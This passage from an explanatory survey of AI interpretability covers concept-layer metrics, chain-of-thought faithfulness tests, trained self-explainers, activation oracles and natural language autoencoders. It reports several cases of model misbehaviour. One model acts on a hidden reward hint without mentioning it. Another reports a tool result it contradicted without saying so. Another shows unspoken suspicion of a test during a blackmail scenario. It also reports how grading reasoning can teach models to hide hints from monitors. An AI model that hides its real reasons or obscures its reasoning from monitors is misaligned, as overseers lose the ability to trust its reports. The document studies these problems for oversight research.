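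Every model has the same list of concepts, so the concept layer takes up a larger share of a smaller model. It makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model of 10 million and 4 per cent in one of eight billion. The error naturally falls faster as that share shrinks, so the faster fall doesn't mean that concepts help. Madsen and colleagues accept this explanation. The results are evidence against a penalty that grows with model size, but they don't show how large the penalty is at eight billion parameters. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size, trained in the same way but without a concept layer.

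The earlier comparison with similar-sized models can't settle this either, because those models had more computing power and different training text. Either difference, as well as the concepts, could have contributed to the gap of about 10 per cent.

Masking caused some of the lost performance. During the first training run, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Guide Labs traced the fall to a schedule that gradually raised the share of masked tokens towards 80 per cent, which left the model too little text to learn from. In short trials of further training on better data, MMLU rose from 0.298 to 0.416 with evenly spread masking rates, and fell to 0.280 with heavy masking. Guessing would score 0.25, since each question has four options. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce RoBERTa's performance, but half of its examples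 had no masks.

### Trusting a measure after training on it

Guide Labs reports that all four of its interpretability measures improved as the models got larger: how well the model predicts the concept labels, how separate the named and unnamed parts are, how much the concept layer contributes to predictions, and how well the tokens a concept promotes match its name. The company trained the model directly on label prediction and separateness. It also trained on something closely related to contribution, by adding a penalty when the unnamed features fail to capture what the named concepts leave out.

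Contribution is the company's measure of coverage. It is the share of the logit, ignoring plus and minus signs, that comes from the named and unnamed parts together. Suppose that in the earlier example the 2.1 came from a named concept and the −0.4 from an unnamed feature. The contribution is then

$$\frac{2.1 + 0.4}{2.1 + 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.76$$

If the two swapped places, so that the unnamed feature supplied the 2.1, the score would be the same, but a reader would understand far less of the prediction. Steerling-8B's score of 0.876 therefore doesn't mean that concepts people can read account for 88 per cent of its predictions. Deleting the residual would also raise the score to 1, but when the company tried this, the model became noticeably less capable, so the residual evidently contains something useful that the other parts miss.

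The first two measures also don't test whether the concepts have the right names. If someone swapped the names "sports" and "cookery" throughout the list of concepts, label prediction, separateness and contribution would all stay the same, because none of them uses the names. Only the fourth measure would fall, because it has a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept's direction makes most likely. This measure is the best evidence of the four, since Guide Labs did not train on it directly. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5, close to the 3.87 that the company had predicted from smaller models.

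Its prediction for separateness depended heavily on the choice of curve. The large model scored 1.55, where lower is better. This was better than the 2.16 predicted by one fitted curve, but considerably worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second curve, which fitted the small models more closely.

Whether a measure stays reliable when models are trained on it depends on what the training can change. Training L2X could change both the explanation and the network that judged it, and the two learned a shared code for the prediction. Masked fine-tuning is much safer because it masks words at random and never rewards the model for a high faithfulness score. The beam search runs after training, when the model can no longer adapt. The measure also closely matches the question of which words would change the label if they were missing, since masking words tests this directly.

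The search still has weaknesses. It tries many combinations of gaps and keeps the most extreme result, so it will favour any combination that the model happens to respond to oddly. Beam search's first place in the table is also weaker evidence than the other methods' scores, because it was the only method that chose its explanations by the measure used to score them. If a refusal requires both debts, the search would rank one first without showing that the other was just as necessary.

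Madsen and colleagues (2024) warn that new approaches come with new arguments for faithfulness, and that people are slow to find the flaws in unfamiliar arguments. They ask researchers to start from a measurable definition of faithfulness that works for every method of the same type. For trained explanations, the measure also needs to come from outside the training, as Jethani and colleagues' evaluator did.

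All the results for Steerling-8B come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them. Even the company's tests on new text use labels from the same network that labelled the training text. If that network labels every passage about a hospital "medicine", even one about parking charges, the model scores best by making the same mistake. Outside researchers could have people label fresh passages and compare those labels with the model's activations. They could also check for leakage by trying to predict a person's gender from the "sports" activation alone, in passages chosen so that sport and gender are unrelated. Finally, they could train a small model on concept labels shuffled between passages. If its contribution score were as high as that of a model trained on the real labels, a high score would not be evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

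## Models trained to explain themselves

A language model will give a reason for its answer when asked. Madsen and colleagues propose such *self-explanations* as the third way to overcome the split between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. In principle, self-explanations could join all three kinds of interpretability research. One model would make a prediction and explain it, researchers would measure how faithful the explanation was, and training would reward the model for explanations that scored well.

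Ordinary training includes no such measurement. Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, and later reward it for replies that raters prefer or for correct final answers. Raters can't see the model's computation, so they reward plausible explanations. If a language model had learned the asthma pattern from the pneumonia records, a doctor would probably prefer an explanation about the patient's age and normal blood pressure to the true one. Training on her ratings would teach the model to write the false explanation.

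Many newer models write out their reasoning as a *chain of thought* before they answer. This text may seem more trustworthy than a reason given afterwards, because the model takes it as input while writing the answer. The text can therefore affect the answer, but standard training doesn't ensure that it does. In their report on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues point out that a chain of thought may describe a plausible reason unconnected to the computation behind the answer.

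### Testing a chain of thought

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a reason for the answer. They give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "Hint: B". If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. For example, if a hint changes the answers to 200 questions and the model mentions it in 60 of them, the chain of thought omits the decisive reason in 70 per cent of those cases. Some answers change by chance when a model answers twice, so researchers also have to estimate how many of the 200 would have changed without a hint.

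In 2023, Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues each reported that chains of thought can misdescribe how a model reached its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models could rely on a hint without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model. The model's instructions contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number when the code was absent, but when it was present the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. This is a toy example, and the researchers say the behaviour is brittle.

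In a second test, researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If a wrong sum in the second line leads to a matching error in the answer, the model used that line. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or corrected the mistake without saying so. It may also have had a second way to reach the answer, like the backup components that complicate the search for circuits. Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, which brings back the out-of-distribution problem.

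Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case in which Opus 4.6 seems to have settled on an answer before using the tool that was supposed to produce it. A user asked the model to calculate a sum with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph indicated that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied more on that than on the tool's result. Anyone who read only the conversation would have assumed that the 491 came from the tool.

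The third test checks whether an account predicts what the model will do when the input changes. It resembles the simulation tests described earlier, but the model itself makes the prediction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions with hints and asked whether its answer would change if they removed the hint. They chose the questions so that about half the answers would change, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases. When the answer did change, the model named the new answer correctly about 10 per cent of the time.

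### Training on measured answers

Li and colleagues then trained models to get such questions right. They ran an experiment on a *target* model, wrote the result as a short statement $E$, and trained an *explainer* to produce that statement when given the question $q$. The training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(E \mid q)\big]$$

where $p(E \mid q)$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the measured result. How convincing the statement sounds makes no difference to the score.

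In one experiment, the explainer had to predict how removing a hint would change the target's answer. In another, it had to predict the effect of activation patching. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole outcome right, including the new answer if the answer changed.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Patching an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
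| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training clearly helped, and Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour better than a different model of the same size did. Li and colleagues attribute this to *privileged access*, a model's ability to draw on its own internals to explain itself. The result of the hint experiment has a simpler explanation. To predict what the target would answer without the hint, a copy of the target only has to ignore the hint and answer the question. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, would answer some of the questions differently, so its predictions would be wrong more often. An explainer that works this way imitates the target's outputs well but doesn't describe how the target produces them.

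That shortcut works less well for patching, because the outcome depends on which word and which layers the researchers patch. Qwen3-8B led Llama-3.1-8B by about 10 points on patching, instead of 25.

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B, with existing labels as the correct answers. The explainer receives a feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt. On 1,550 features that were not in the training data, a language model rated how closely each description matched the label:

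| Method | Match with existing labels, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, activations aligned first | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, no alignment | 63.9 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five settings | 40.1 |

An earlier model from the same family did as well as the target itself, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved by 10 points when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's. "Privileged access" may therefore be little more than already using the same internal format. An explainer that shares this format also needs less data. With labels for 0.8 per cent of the features,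 Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final score on this test, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent.

The trained explainer also worked on complete activations, which it had not seen in training, but its advantage over the untrained model was smaller. It scored 49.7 against the untrained model's 43.3 on how well its descriptions predicted where an activation would be strong. The labels are a weak standard too, as the random baselines for sparse autoencoders showed.

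These experiments also don't produce a model that explains itself. Li and colleagues train a copy of the model to describe the original, which they keep fixed, so the copy's statements may no longer describe the copy. Because they train a separate explainer for each kind of question, the results don't show that a model trained to report the influence of hints would also report an influence that nobody had measured.

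### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a single model that could answer any question about another model's activations. A user records activations from the target and asks the *oracle* a question about them in plain English. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and near the start of its computation the activation $h$ at each placeholder becomes

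$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the recorded activation. The fraction rescales $v$ to the size of $h$, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without adjustment.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone the target was told to use. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. This last task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

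Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that withhold information. Other researchers had fine-tuned twenty of them to help a user guess a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. It had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so it had generalised to a kind of model absent from its training. On one of the study's four tasks, however, a method that only queried the model did better than the oracle.

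An oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. It may recover the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text, a problem called *text inversion*. In one check, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave the models only a name. The name alone didn't answer a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?", so the oracle had to find the answer in the activations. Oracles for the three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. Untrained open models were right about 5 per cent of the time. The models that had learned the facts could state them more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly, so an oracle is useful here only if a model conceals what it has learned.

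These tests also required the original model, because the researchers trained each oracle on it and then applied the oracle to a fine-tuned copy. An auditor who suspects a fault may not have a version of the model from before the fault appeared.

Later results were less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong and confidently invented details when pressed to be specific. Text inversion accounted for many of their apparent successes.

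Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems with better training questions. They had a language model split the target's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle had to answer using activations from the first part. On their own tests, which correct for guessing, this change raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. The oracles still often invented details.

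Bauer and colleagues also found that some poor results came from how researchers had scored the answers. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But the probability it gave "yes" was higher when "yes" was correct than when it wasn't, with an AUC of 0.83.

Users can partly protect themselves from wrong answers by asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the questions still had an answer. Out of 100 questions, a user would get about 18 right answers and 1 wrong one, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong. This is better for an auditor who will act on each answer, but it doesn't catch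 errors that the oracle makes consistently.

### Rewarding a description for what it preserves

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this limit with a *natural language autoencoder*, which works like a sparse autoencoder but has ordinary text in place of the list of features. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training tries to minimise

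$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Here, a closer reconstruction earns a higher reward. Both copies first learn from summaries written by another language model, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. After this first stage they recover 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, and after full training they recover 60 to 80 per cent.

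This reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code, as the selector and predictor did in L2X. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

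The descriptions can still be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. An error like this may earn a reward, because the name helps the reconstructor identify the topic as Korean history. Translating the description into French would preserve the false claim, so the check for a private code would miss it. The researchers' results fit this worry. When they deleted single claims, deleting a true one damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim related to the topic damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy.

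During training, the descriptions became more informative on all the researchers' tests, although sometimes only slightly. The writing in them got worse, and the rate of false claims remained substantial and changed little. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that reappeared at several nearby words were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

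Used like this, the descriptions can help researchers find real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. As in the pancreas study, the explanation supplied a hypothesis that other evidence confirmed.

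The descriptions can also point to things that a chain of thought leaves out. In one safety test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. It didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions included references to a constructed scenario. Across many tests, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion, though the model's own text almost never did. They showed it in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

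The researchers could not directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, which should weaken the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They then found fewer signs of that suspicion in the descriptions, which is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something real. The result also means that a monitor who reads only the chain of thought can miss a factor that might affect how the model behaves.

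### What a model can put into words

A model may leave something out of its explanation because training never rewarded it for including it. It may also be unable to include it. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model can report. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged the effect of a small change in an activation on the model's final layer, at that token and all later ones, over 1,000 prompts:

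$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

This, combined with the model's last step, gives a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Adding more of the "rugby" direction makes the model more likely to output "rugby", now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The researchers call activations built from a few of them the *J-space*, which accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

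In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one, it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 per cent, and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

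The method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. Another experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can use information without having it ready to report. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared among the leading J-space words. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among those words, even though the model must have used the grammar in both cases.

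The model can also do some reasoning without writing it down. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers, but the output contained only the sentence. A chain of thought can therefore omit whole steps and still lead to the right answer. These readings are also incomplete, because the basic method covers only concepts that a single token can name.

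### When the explanation earns the reward

Grading a chain of thought can make it less faithful. Suppose a grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions a planted hint. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring hints or by following them without saying so. If the hints are usually right, the second option scores higher. Baker and colleagues (2025) warned of this kind of outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Developers can reduce the risk by hiding the chain of thought from the grader and rewarding only the final answer, but this doesn't reward a faithful chain of thought either.

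Rewarding explanations for agreeing with a measurement, as Li and colleagues do, is safer than rewarding them for looking good, because convincing but false explanations earn less reward. In their work the target of the explanation stays fixed, but if a single model both predicts and explains, training could change its behaviour as well as its explanations. A model that always followed the hint could describe its use of hints perfectly, yet its answers would be wrong whenever the hint was wrong. Developers would therefore also have to reward correct answers to questions with misleading hints, and compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

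Li and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, since developers could deliberately train a model to behave as its explanations say it should. The J-space researchers tried something similar. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

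So the new words had a functional role in that experiment. But the result also shows that training on what a model would say can change what an auditor finds inside it. An auditor who treated "honest" in the J-space as evidence of honesty would need to confirm it with behavioural tests that weren't used in the training. Li and colleagues similarly recommend, for their explainers, checking what a model says about itself against experiments on the model when the stakes are high.
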